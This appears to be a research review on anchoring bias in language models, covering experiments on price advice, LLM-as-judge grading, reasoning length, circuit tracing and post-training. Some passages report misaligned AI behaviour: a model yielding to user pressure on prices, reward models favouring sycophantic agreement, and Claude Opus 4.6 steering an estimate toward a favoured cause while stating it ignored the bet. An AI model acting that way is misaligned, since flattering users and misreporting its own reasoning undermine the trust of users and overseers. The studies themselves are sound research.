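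When the user kept challenging a recommendation with a plausible price far from Claude's own, Claude's responses looked more like giving in than weighing evidence. Most answers either matched the user's price exactly or stayed close to the original recommendation. Hardly any fell between the two, where a listener combining two pieces of evidence would usually end up. Repeating a price also adds little evidence beyond showing that the user is serious, yet Claude eventually adopted many of the prices it had at first resisted.

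The brief still had some influence when Claude was challenged repeatedly. In the conversations that remained unresolved, Claude still rejected $10 in 87 per cent of cases, but $160 in only 19 per cent. The case against $10 is stronger because the company would lose money on every shirt, while $160 only conflicts with how it planned to position the product, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef regard the two prices as equally indefensible.

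In a final variation, Cohen and Hage-Youssef replaced the exact figures in the brief with vague ranges, or left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. A listener who knows less should rely more on a suggestion, but the suggested prices and their sources had about the same influence as with the original brief. This result is harder to explain as inference about the speaker. However, the models may not have become much less certain, since they would still have known roughly what a premium T-shirt costs.

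One model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed little or no systematic sensitivity to either the suggested price or its source, and Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped it because its answers were unreliable. Low sensitivity to a suggested number therefore does not guarantee good judgement.

### Earlier scores shown to a model judge

Developers often have one language model grade another's work. If the grader rejects an answer and the other model revises it, the earlier score may still be in the prompt when the grader reads the new version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the next grade.

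Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Each prompt included either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew each earlier score at random from below the pass mark and presented it as genuine.

Adding the block lowered the average grade for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable change. The share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

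The scores were random, but the judges were given no indication of this. Kapetanovic and colleagues state that they did not show that models follow values they know to be random. A previous grader's low score is normally evidence that a text has faults, and they cite research in which people with noisy ratings benefit from seeing earlier scores. The experiment therefore belongs with those in which a number has a plausible source, even though these scores carried no information.

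If the judges were using the score as evidence, a 1.0 should have lowered their grades more than a 3.9. The researchers checked this for GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing. Its average grade was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the note about a revision and 4.36 with the full block. The probability that the grade began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 0.07 to almost 1, with practically no difference between earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. GPT-4.1's anchoring index across those scores was about zero, even though it had lowered its grade.

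On a summary of a different subject, GPT-4.1 did respond to the size of the number. Its grade rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27. When Kapetanovic and colleagues warned it to disregard earlier scores and other records, the index fell to about zero. But the block still lowered the average grade by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning, so measuring only the index would have made the warning appear to work.

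The cause of the remaining drop is unclear. A judge might reasonably infer that a text on its third attempt has failed before, whatever the score. The block also changed the layout of the prompt. The researchers did not test a version with an irrelevant number in the same place, so they can't attribute the drop to the earlier score itself.

They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories according to whether they complied with the rules. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6 per cent of these correctly when it saw no earlier label, and 11.3 per cent when it saw the wrong one. The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for these, its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent.

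These figures show that wrong labels reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy, but not that it was wrong to pay attention to them. Without an earlier label, GPT-4.1 labeled 215 of the 441 messages correctly. The original classifier had labeled 219 correctly, so a judge who knew both figures would have had good reason to take its labels seriously. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels, so any weight it gave them was bound to reduce its accuracy. If it had seen the classifier's real labels, about half would have been correct, and following them might have prevented as many mistakes as it caused.

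GPT-4.1 and the classifier tended to make the same mistakes, which is one reason for caution. Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label in 66 per cent of the first group. Agreement between two judges who share errors is weaker evidence than it seems, so a sensible judge would discount the earlier label.

A developer may also want independent grades because showing one judge another's grade can make the system's answer worse, even if both reason well. Suppose the system averages two grades for a text, and one judge gives it 2 while the other would give it 4 on its own. The average should be 3. If the second judge sees the first grade and compromises on 3, the average becomes 2.5, because the first grade now counts twice. The simplest remedy is to leave the earlier grade out of the prompt.

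Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the record worked better on the messages than on the summary. With the warning, its accuracy on the second group was 74.4 per cent whether or not it saw a wrong label. Pragmatic inference and simple obedience to the instruction both predict this kind of improvement. Under pragmatic inference, the warning gives the judge a reason to think the label is irrelevant.

### The combination that would decide the matter

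An experiment that combined Bose's quantities with Jhang's labels would distinguish the two explanations. The prompt would ask about an unfamiliar quantity and attribute the number to a random generator. A model that copies numbers whenever it lacks an answer should still have a high anchoring index, while a model that makes an inference about the source should have an index of about zero.

Some earlier results come close to this test. Valencia-Clavijo found that small models moved their answers towards a number from a wheel of fortune. The decision model Jev changed its prison sentences according to a dice total. These results suggest that random numbers can influence models that have no firm answer. But neither study presented the same numbers as informative, so neither can show how much the random source reduced their effect.

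Wholly invented quantities also have a drawback, because if a model has no idea of the answer, a random number is about as good a guess as any other. A better test would use quantities that the model knows roughly, where its unanchored answers vary within a limited range. Moving towards a random number would then make its estimates less accurate on average, and the index for the random number would measure that error directly.

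Suppose the model's knowledge justifies an index of 0.5 for a trusted source. If the model scored 0.5 for that source and 0.2 for a random one, the 0.2 would be a mistake, and the 0.3 difference would depend on what the prompt said about the source.

The model would also have to treat the label as true. Participants in the wine experiment rolled their own dice to remove any doubt, and a model that can run code could draw the random number itself.

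| | Number given as informative, or with no stated source | Number labelled random |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity known** | **Tested.** The index was 0.000 for gpt-oss-120B on familiar facts. With a reliable source, it was 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on questions whose answers they knew to varying degrees. | **Tested, but not decisive.** The index was near 0 in five of six set-ups and too noisy to interpret in Qwen3-8B. A model that knows the answer should ignore the number under any explanation. |
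| **Quantity unknown or only roughly known** | **Tested only with invented quantities.** The index was 0.90 to 1.01 for gpt-oss-120B, as both copying and inference predict. | **Not tested against the same number from an informed source. This would decide the matter:** inference predicts an index near 0, and copying predicts about the same index as for an informed source. |

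## Giving the model more reasoning and tracing the number inside it

If a model anchors because it stops adjusting too soon, letting it reason for longer should weaken the effect. This is easy to test because users can often limit the length of a model's chain of thought. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) varied that limit and found that anchoring persisted however much the models reasoned.

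### Longer reasoning on the same scenarios

The study used 30 decision scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. It tested four reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3) with limits of up to 8,192 tokens. For comparison, it ran Claude and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off and tested non-reasoning versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model answered every version of a scenario ten times at each limit, for 12,350 calls in total.

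The token limits did not reliably predict how much the models reasoned. Claude averaged 437 tokens under a limit of 1,024 and only 620 under a limit of 8,192. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens at every limit above zero, because the service turned the limit into a general effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest limit, and they reasoned even when the limit was zero. The study therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model wrote.

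On average, the anchors moved the models' choices by 0.163 of the length of the answer scale. The shift ranged from 0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in the non-reasoning version of Claude, and its size had no reliable relationship with the amount of reasoning. Across all six biases together, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031, but this could easily be chance (p = .157).

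The instruction to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring slightly, by 0.015 (p = .057), or about a tenth of the effect. It is hard to say why, since restating an anchor puts it into the text a second time, which should strengthen any tendency to copy it. Perhaps the instruction made the models treat the number as something to check, but a reduction this small on five scenarios could also be chance.

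The main result is weaker evidence against insufficient adjustment than it seems. The model is asked how much of a resource an imaginary manager should allocate, a question with no correct answer. Simmons and colleagues found that extra effort moved people away from an anchor only when they knew which direction to adjust. When the anchor is 87 per cent, nothing in the scenario indicates whether that is too much or too little, so more reasoning need not move the model's answer further from 87.

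### Studies in which reasoning models anchored less

Two other studies came to the opposite conclusion. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* introduced a dataset called SynAnchors, with 60 questions that follow a comparative question and 40 that follow an irrelevant number. Among the 11 models it tested, the two reasoning models had the lowest anchoring indices after comparative questions, 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.32 for Qwen3. GPT-4o came next with 0.34, and the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.62.

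This comparison can't show that reasoning was responsible. Most of the other models were far smaller and probably knew less about the subjects, and GPT-4o came close to the reasoning models without a long chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 had also helped write the questions. The scoring favoured models with steady answers, because it ignored the sign of the index on each question. A model whose answers vary at random would score above zero even if the anchors had no effect.

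The study's prompting experiments are more useful because they keep the model the same. One prompt told two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to set their own criteria before accepting any reference value, and then to reason for up to 128 tokens. The index fell from 0.39 to 0.31 for Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 for Qwen. Asking only for a second, more accurate answer lowered Llama's index to 0.37 but raised Qwen's to 0.56. So the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than a second attempt. But the first prompt also implied that the reference value might be unreliable, which would reduce anchoring even if it came from pragmatic inference.

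In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from online listings. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target. In others, they also told the buyer about this tactic. They scored each result on a scale where 1 means the buyer paid its target price and 0 means it paid the most it was assumed to accept. The table shows how far the buyer's score fell when the seller opened high.

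| Buyer | Fall when not told of the tactic | Fall when told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning, built on Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

If the seller hoped to let a flat for $2,550 and the buyer hoped to get it for $1,530, a fall of 0.40 means the buyer pays about $286 more.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. That holds for QwQ with or without a warning that the opening price was inflated, but o1 did better than GPT-4o only with the warning. Pragmatic inference explains this well, because the warning changes what a model can infer from the opening price about the seller's real target, and a model that reasons for longer may make better use of the warning.

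Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A model bargaining as a buyer always has the goal of lowering the price, whereas a model choosing an allocation has no set direction in which to adjust. Factual questions fall in between, since reasoning can help a model work out an answer from facts it has learned. Longer reasoning might therefore reduce anchoring when the model has a known direction, relevant facts or information about the anchor's source, and do little otherwise. No study has varied these separately. The bargaining models also differed in how they were trained, as well as in how long they reasoned.

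A lower index is not always an improvement. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Gemini 3.8 Flash's index for a reliable source was 0.22 with low reasoning and 0.01 with high reasoning. This may be noise, or the model may have worked out more of the answers itself. But if its estimates were still uncertain, it was ignoring useful information.

### When a model visibly adjusts

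Sometimes a chain of thought does look like adjustment. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was at most 40 million. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows successive estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, along with repeated assurances that the model was ignoring the bet.

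The model moved in steps and stopped at the first estimate that was good enough, much as Simmons and colleagues describe. But here "good enough" seems to have meant helpful to the good cause. The bias came from the model's preference for one outcome, and each further step added to it. So a long series of revisions doesn't show that a model is correcting an error, even when the model writes that it is. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models often did this, while Qwen and Gemini models were more open about aiming for the good cause.

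### Showing the model both sides

One can test selective accessibility by giving a model information that points away from the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* comes close to this with a test that used questions from Yasseri and Reher's forecasting game, including 12 that came with a high or low prediction attributed to a member of the game's team. Every prompt also contained a first hint, usually a relevant fact such as last week's figure.

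Lou and Sun first tried several ways of making GPT-4 and GPT-4o reason more carefully about these 12 questions. None had a clear effect. Dividing the shifts they report for GPT-4 by the gaps between the predictions gives these average indices:

- 0.88 with the ordinary prompt
- 0.89 with a chain of thought
- 0.87 when the model reflected on its answer and corrected it
- 0.89 when the prompt told it to ignore the prediction

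The last result may partly reflect the wording of the instruction, which described the prediction as an expert's answer and gave no reason to doubt it. Treating the prediction as informative was therefore as reasonable as before.

Showing GPT-4 both predictions together seemed to work better. In a question about the temperature in Ottawa, the first hint was last Sunday's temperature of 68°F and the two predictions were 60 and 76. GPT-4 answered 68 with only the first hint and 68.5 with both predictions. Lou and Sun found that on 8 of the 12 questions, answers returned to about what they had been without a prediction.

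On the other four, both predictions had moved GPT-4's answer in the same direction. The table compares these four with three of the eight. The answers after a single prediction come from the chain-of-thought version.

| Question | First hint only | After low prediction | After high prediction | Midpoint of those two | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Ottawa) | 68.0 | 60.9 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
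| 5 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,216 | 3,078 |
| 6 | 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 452,063 | 453,543 |
| 9 | 4,206,205 | 5,307,623 | 6,230,228 | 5,768,926 | 5,692,238 |
| 11 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

The last four answers stayed close to the midpoint. If a second prediction removed the influence of the first, they should also have returned to where they started. So in most cases the two predictions seem to have pulled against each other, cancelling out only when they lay on opposite sides of the original answer. Questions 5 and 12 fit this less well, because GPT-4 returned to its original answer even though the midpoint was somewhat higher. It may have fallen back on the first hint when the predictions disagreed.

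The answers could still be right, because a listener who trusts two forecasters equally should give their predictions equal weight, and should raise a low estimate if both say it is too low. The comparison also treats the answer after only the first hint as unbiased, although in the Ottawa question GPT-4 just repeated last week's temperature. Finding out whether the second prediction helped would require comparing the answers with what happened.

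The test is also indirect evidence about selective accessibility, because it supplied a second number but no facts about the quantity. SynAnchors did add facts. For example, the prompt for a question about plastic waste from British homes included the fact that the country has about 27.8 million households. With such facts added, the index after comparative questions rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.39 to 0.41, and fell for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.46 to 0.42. These results give selective accessibility little support, but the added facts were neutral background, not reasons against the anchor like those in Mussweiler and Strack's study with car experts.

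### Restoring one activation at a time

Researchers can also look for the anchor's effect inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention components move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward components transform the information held at each token. Activation patching tests which activations matter by copying them from one run of the model into another.

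The SynAnchors study used three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the whole question, including the anchor, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens they are interested in, such as the anchor and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities of the model's answers.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, for a single token at a single layer. If the probabilities move back towards those of the clean run, that activation was important.

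The researchers measure the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the noise moves the answer probabilities 0.8 away from those in the clean run, and restoring the anchor's activation at layer 5 reduces this distance to 0.5. The activation's score is the reduction, 0.3.

The study applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using ten questions on which the model had already shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly before the middle layers, and they generally mattered no more than the words naming the subject of the question. The model's own answer to the comparative question hardly mattered. The study concludes that anchoring is shallow and compares it to a simple form of selective accessibility.

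That conclusion needs caution because restoring an activation at the anchor's position can help only until attention has moved the number to the place where the model forms its answer. The result therefore shows when the model picks up the number, but a later layer could still determine how much the number affects the answer. The small role of the model's comparison also fits poorly with selective accessibility, the theory that testing the anchor biases the estimate.

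### Finding a whole pathway

Activation patching is slow because each activation needs its own run, and a model has a very large number of connections. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), Hillary Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Feldman used a faster approximation to look for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for most of an effect.

The researchers turned 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on the anchor number. A control version replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. Both versions listed the same options, so the anchor's presence among them could not explain a difference in the results. The researchers measured the anchor's effect using the logit difference between the correct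 option and the option matching the anchor.

They found the circuits as follows:

1. Run both versions of the prompt and record how much each connection's activation differs between them.
2. Calculate how much the logit difference would change if that activation changed slightly. This is its gradient.
3. Multiply the two. If an activation differs by 0.2 and its gradient is 1.5, the estimated effect of that connection is 0.3.
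4. Rank the connections by the size of their effects and keep the top few per cent as the circuit.
5. Run the control prompt again, leaving the circuit alone but setting every other connection to its value from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the effect, the model should still behave as though it had seen no anchor.

The last step gives a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (logit difference with the circuit kept − logit difference with the anchor) ÷ (logit difference without the anchor − logit difference with the anchor)

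Suppose the logit difference is 1.79 without the anchor and 0.41 with it. If keeping the circuit gives 1.50, its faithfulness is (1.50 − 0.41)/(1.79 − 0.41), or 0.79.

The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four models anchored. Low anchors lowered the average answer by 4 to 14 per cent of the range of options, and high anchors raised it by 2 to 20 per cent. The best method for finding circuits had a faithfulness of 0.92 to 0.97, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Methods that selected whole components instead of connections scored 0.36 to 0.71, and random sets of connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33.

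These averages give a lot of weight to large circuits. With 5 per cent of the connections, faithfulness ranged from 0.41 for low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama to full recovery for high anchors in both Qwen models. So a small part of the network often, but not always, accounts for most of the effect.

Each model used much the same circuit for low and high anchors. The top 5 per cent of connections for the two kinds of anchor overlapped by about two thirds, and a circuit found with one kind worked almost as well with the other. The base and instruction-tuned versions also shared about two thirds of their top connections, but their small circuits were less interchangeable. In the base Qwen model, the model's own circuit for low anchors had a faithfulness of 0.92, while the instruction-tuned version's circuit scored 0.29.

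The important connections were mostly in the early layers in the Llama family, which agrees with SynAnchors, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen family, so anchoring is not always shallow.

The shared circuit suggests that these models have a general way of carrying a number from the prompt to the answer. This fits copying better than selective accessibility, under which low and high anchors should bring different facts to mind. Selective accessibility is still possible, because the same connections could carry different facts. The measure also favours copying, since it records how strongly the anchor's own option competes with the correct one. It might barely register a shift to an option between the two.

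### Whether reading in order makes anchoring unavoidable

*Bias by Necessity* (May 2026) claims that anchoring follows from the order in which language models process text. Most process it from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If an anchor comes before a question, attention passes some information about the anchor to the question's tokens. The paper concludes that the answer must depend on the anchor, even if the anchor is irrelevant.

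It states this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. According to its theorem, the mutual information between the anchor and the answer, given the question, is always above zero. The proof has several problems:

- Mutual information has no direction. A model that always moved away from the anchor would satisfy the theorem, although the paper defines anchoring as movement towards it.
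- Information that reaches the question need not reach the answer, because later layers can discard it. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would meet the theorem's assumptions without its answer depending on the anchor.
- The paper estimates the minimum at 3.2 nats, a unit of information, for a typical model with 32 layers. But in an experiment with two equally likely anchors, the answer can reveal at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about which one the model saw.

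The paper also tested 12 models and found anchoring rates of 38 to 51 per cent in the six for which it gives figures. What it calls frontier models are from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, which was already about two years old. Newer models that also read from left to right can do much better. In Jhang's experiment, random numbers did not noticeably pull the average estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards them, though they may still have had a small influence.

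The way a model's architecture processes text can't by itself determine how strongly the model anchors, because the same model can anchor more or less depending on the prompt. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average index for random numbers rose in gpt-oss-120b and appeared to fall in Qwen3-8B.

The paper's more specific claim, that earlier anchors have more influence, has better support. Its model of how influence declines with position fit the results from the 12 models well. In an experiment with 289 people, anchoring was also stronger when the anchor came before some background information than when it came after. The paper reports this effect as 0.52 standard deviations, within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but its own averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about 0.79, well above that range.

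Even a sound proof that models' answers depend on earlier numbers would not show that models are irrational. The same argument applies to every earlier word, including those that identify a number's source, and a model would be useless if its answers could not depend on what it had read.

### Why a pathway does not show an error

Tracing how a number passes through a model does not show whether the model should have used it. Someone who tells a model that 2 per cent of patients have a disease wants that figure to affect its estimate, so that figure also has to pass from the prompt to the answer. In the circuit study, following the anchor was a mistake because the number came from a slot machine. The researchers knew this from the prompt and could not have learned it from the circuit alone.

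Circuits could still help distinguish copying from inference. Researchers could trace the same number in two prompts, one that says it came from a slot machine and one that says it came from a reference work. If the model copies whatever number it sees, the pathway from the number to the answer should have about the same effect in both. If the model takes the source into account, information from the words describing the source should weaken the number's effect in the slot machine prompt. To decide whether the remaining effect was too large, researchers would also need to know how reliable the source was and how uncertain the model was to begin with.

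The same test would show whether it is safe to disable the pathway. If the model processes random and informative numbers through the same pathway, disabling it might make the model ignore a number from a slot machine, but also last year's sales when a user asks for a forecast.

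## Comparing models before and after conversational training

In the circuit study, base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared about two thirds of the connections that mattered most for anchoring. This suggests that the tendency predates conversational training, but one can also plausibly argue that conversational training causes it.

### How training could teach a model to follow numbers

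When people compare two responses, they may favour the one that builds on what the user said. If a user wonders whether the Mississippi is about 1,200 miles long, an answer of 1,500 may seem more responsive than one of 2,300. A model trained on many such choices could learn to treat any number in a prompt as relevant.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference would spread. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, without moving too far from where it started. Ideally, the result is

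new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward.

Suppose answers near the user's number score one point higher than other answers, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of a nearby answer by e, or about 2.7. If the model originally gave nearby answers a probability of 30 per cent, that probability rises to 54 per cent. If it was confident of a different answer and gave nearby answers only 1 per cent, their probability rises to 2.7 per cent.

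Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user expressed a false belief. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. Generating several responses and keeping the best-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

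So the same training can teach a model to agree with users on some questions and correct them on others. The experiment also tested stated beliefs, and a number mentioned in passing may not affect people's choices in the same way.

If the training hypothesis is right, assistants should anchor more than their base models, and a user's own number should have more influence than an incidental one. The formula also implies that training should strengthen the link between confidence and resistance to anchors, because training has most effect where the model was unsure.

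### Anchoring before and after instruction tuning

Owusu and Feldman tested three Llama and three Qwen models in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. Each set of three included a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a distilled model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled Qwen model was built on a different base model, one specialized for mathematics.

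The researchers used 50 factual questions. In one prompt, they wrote that a slot machine had stopped on 64, then asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. In another, the number was 79, and a control prompt contained only the question. For each prompt, they computed the probabilities of the same nine answers, which for Gandhi ran from 64 to 79.

Confidence was measured as the highest probability the model gave to any answer in the control prompt, and the anchor's effect as the total variation distance from the control. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, that distance was about 0.04 lower. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for confidence.

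When the two families were combined, confidence predicted resistance much more strongly after post-training, as expected from the formula. Separately, only Qwen showed this increase. Its fall in distance for each standard deviation of confidence grew from 0.023 in the base model to 0.084 after instruction tuning, while Llama's was 0.055 before and 0.053 after. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express confidence on different scales, which would hide the link when their results are combined.

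The researchers also counted how often the average estimate moved towards the anchor. Movement in a random direction would give about 50 per cent.

| Model | Towards low anchor | Towards high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 92% | 92% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Llama, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, base | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen, distilled | 74% | 90% |

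The base models' estimates moved towards a slot machine's number on nearly every question, and instruction tuning made them do so less consistently. This is strong evidence against post-training as the origin of anchoring. In Valencia-Clavijo's study, the estimates of GPT-Neo-125M, a small base model, also mostly moved towards the wheel's number.

The table shows how often the estimates moved towards the anchor but not how far, so post-training could still make anchoring stronger. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* compared the same base and instruction-tuned models on 100 questions. The shifts below are percentages of the range between the lowest and highest options.

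| Model | Average shift, low anchor | Average shift, high anchor | Total variation distance, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 0.06 and 0.10 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 0.15 and 0.16 |
| Qwen, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 0.20 and 0.26 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 0.37 and 0.44 |

The instruction-tuned models again moved towards the anchor on fewer questions, but they sometimes moved much further, and their average shift was larger in three of the four comparisons.

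Not all of the extra movement was anchoring. With high anchors, instruction tuning increased the total variation distance in Llama even though the average shift towards the anchor fell. Owusu and Feldman also warn that some of the changes they measured in instruction-tuned models, especially after low anchors, may reflect general instability. Their control prompt left out the sentence about the slot machine, so some of the effect could come from that odd sentence rather than the number in it. The later study avoided this by keeping the sentence in its control prompts.

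### Why the format of the prompt matters

Assistants usually receive prompts in a chat format, with markers showing whose turn it is. Base models are trained on little text in that format, so comparisons can be misleading. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) demonstrated the problem using multiple-choice questions with cues to a wrong answer, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B.

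When the base and post-trained models both read plain text, post-training made models in four of six families less likely to switch from a correct answer to the suggested one. In one family, OLMo-2, the switching rate rose from 33 to 43 per cent. In chat format, post-training appeared to make switching more common in four families, but four of the six base models could barely answer the questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to switch from.

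The researchers then trained a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a misleading cue. In chat format, the model now followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even without this training, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate of following cues from 22 to 69 per cent on a set of questions where an assistant had followed the cue.

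These results suggest that the base model already tended to follow cues, and that learning to answer as an assistant was enough to bring this tendency into chat, without any reward for agreement.

Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning and found that the cues had more influence afterwards in 12 of 13 comparisons. This stage rewarded answers that a program could check rather than answers that people preferred, so some other feature of the training must have caused at least part of the increase. The cues named an answer option, not a quantity, so the results may not fully apply to numerical anchors.

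In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of the base model from that of the instruction data. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including anchoring. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

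This too suggests that much of a model's bias arises before post-training. However, the two base models also differed in architecture, and the result concerns the whole pattern of biases, so anchoring alone could behave differently. The experiment also didn't include training on human preferences, which is the hypothesized cause.

### Learning the habit from ordinary text

Anchoring could still be related to conversation despite the base models' results, because the people who wrote most of these models' training text usually followed Grice's maxims without thinking about it.

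A model could acquire the habit of a cooperative listener by learning to predict such text, without any training as an assistant. The habit would then fail in unusual cases, such as a sentence about a slot machine.

But text also repeats itself for reasons unrelated to helpfulness. A report that mentions 64 once is likely to mention it again, so a model could learn just to copy recent numbers. Either habit would make a base model follow a number from a slot machine. Only a model that had learned something about speakers should follow the same number more closely when it comes from an expert, but Owusu and Feldman did not vary the source.

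### Whether models infer what speakers mean by numbers

If assistants anchor because they are good at working out what speakers mean, they should show the same skill with numbers in other settings. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. The models read that someone had bought an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop and told a friend it cost a certain amount. They then gave the probability of various actual prices.

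People who hear that a kettle cost $10,000 usually take it as an exaggeration. They also tend to read $50 as "about $50" and $48 as exactly $48. The models took exaggerated prices too literally and, unlike people, read round prices like $50 as more exact than prices like $48. Their answers correlated with people's at between 0.37 and 0.53.

When the researchers asked how likely various prices were in the first place, the models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.9. The models had the information about prices they needed but did not combine it properly with what the speaker might have meant.

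Tsvilodub and colleagues then showed the models an example of reasoning, in the style of the Rational Speech Act framework, that considered the speaker's goals and the usual price before interpreting the remark. The correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.60. Prompts that mentioned only one of these considerations helped about as much, so the models may not have needed the full chain of inference.

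All three models had already had extensive post-training, which had evidently not made them skilled at interpreting numbers, so they are less likely to have anchored by reasoning carefully about speakers. They may instead have had a cruder habit of treating every number as relevant. Newer models may reason better. Repeating Zhang and Schwarz's DVD drive test could help show whether they do, since a precise price should carry extra weight in that test only if it comes from the retailer.

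### The balance between informing and pleasing

A number can also influence an assistant because agreeing with it pleases the user. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an extended Rational Speech Act model to estimate how much weight language models give to pleasing people. The language models had to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. The options were four descriptions, such as "amazing", and their negations.

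In the speech-act model, the value of a remark has three parts:

value = a × how well it informs + b × how much it pleases + c × how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project

Informing is measured by the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating, and pleasing by the rating the listener is expected to infer. Suppose the true rating is one star. "Terrible" gives the listener an 80 per cent chance of inferring it and an expected rating of 1.2, while "not amazing" gives 30 per cent and 2.2. Leaving out the third part, a speaker with weights of 0.8 on informing and 0.2 on pleasing values "terrible" at 0.06 and "not amazing" at −0.52, and so says "terrible". With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, "terrible" is worth 0.77 and "not amazing" 1.18, so the speaker says "not amazing".

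Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights throughout preference training, using two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised following instructions and telling the truth led to more weight on informing, while feedback that emphasised being helpful and harmless led to more weight on pleasing. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method.

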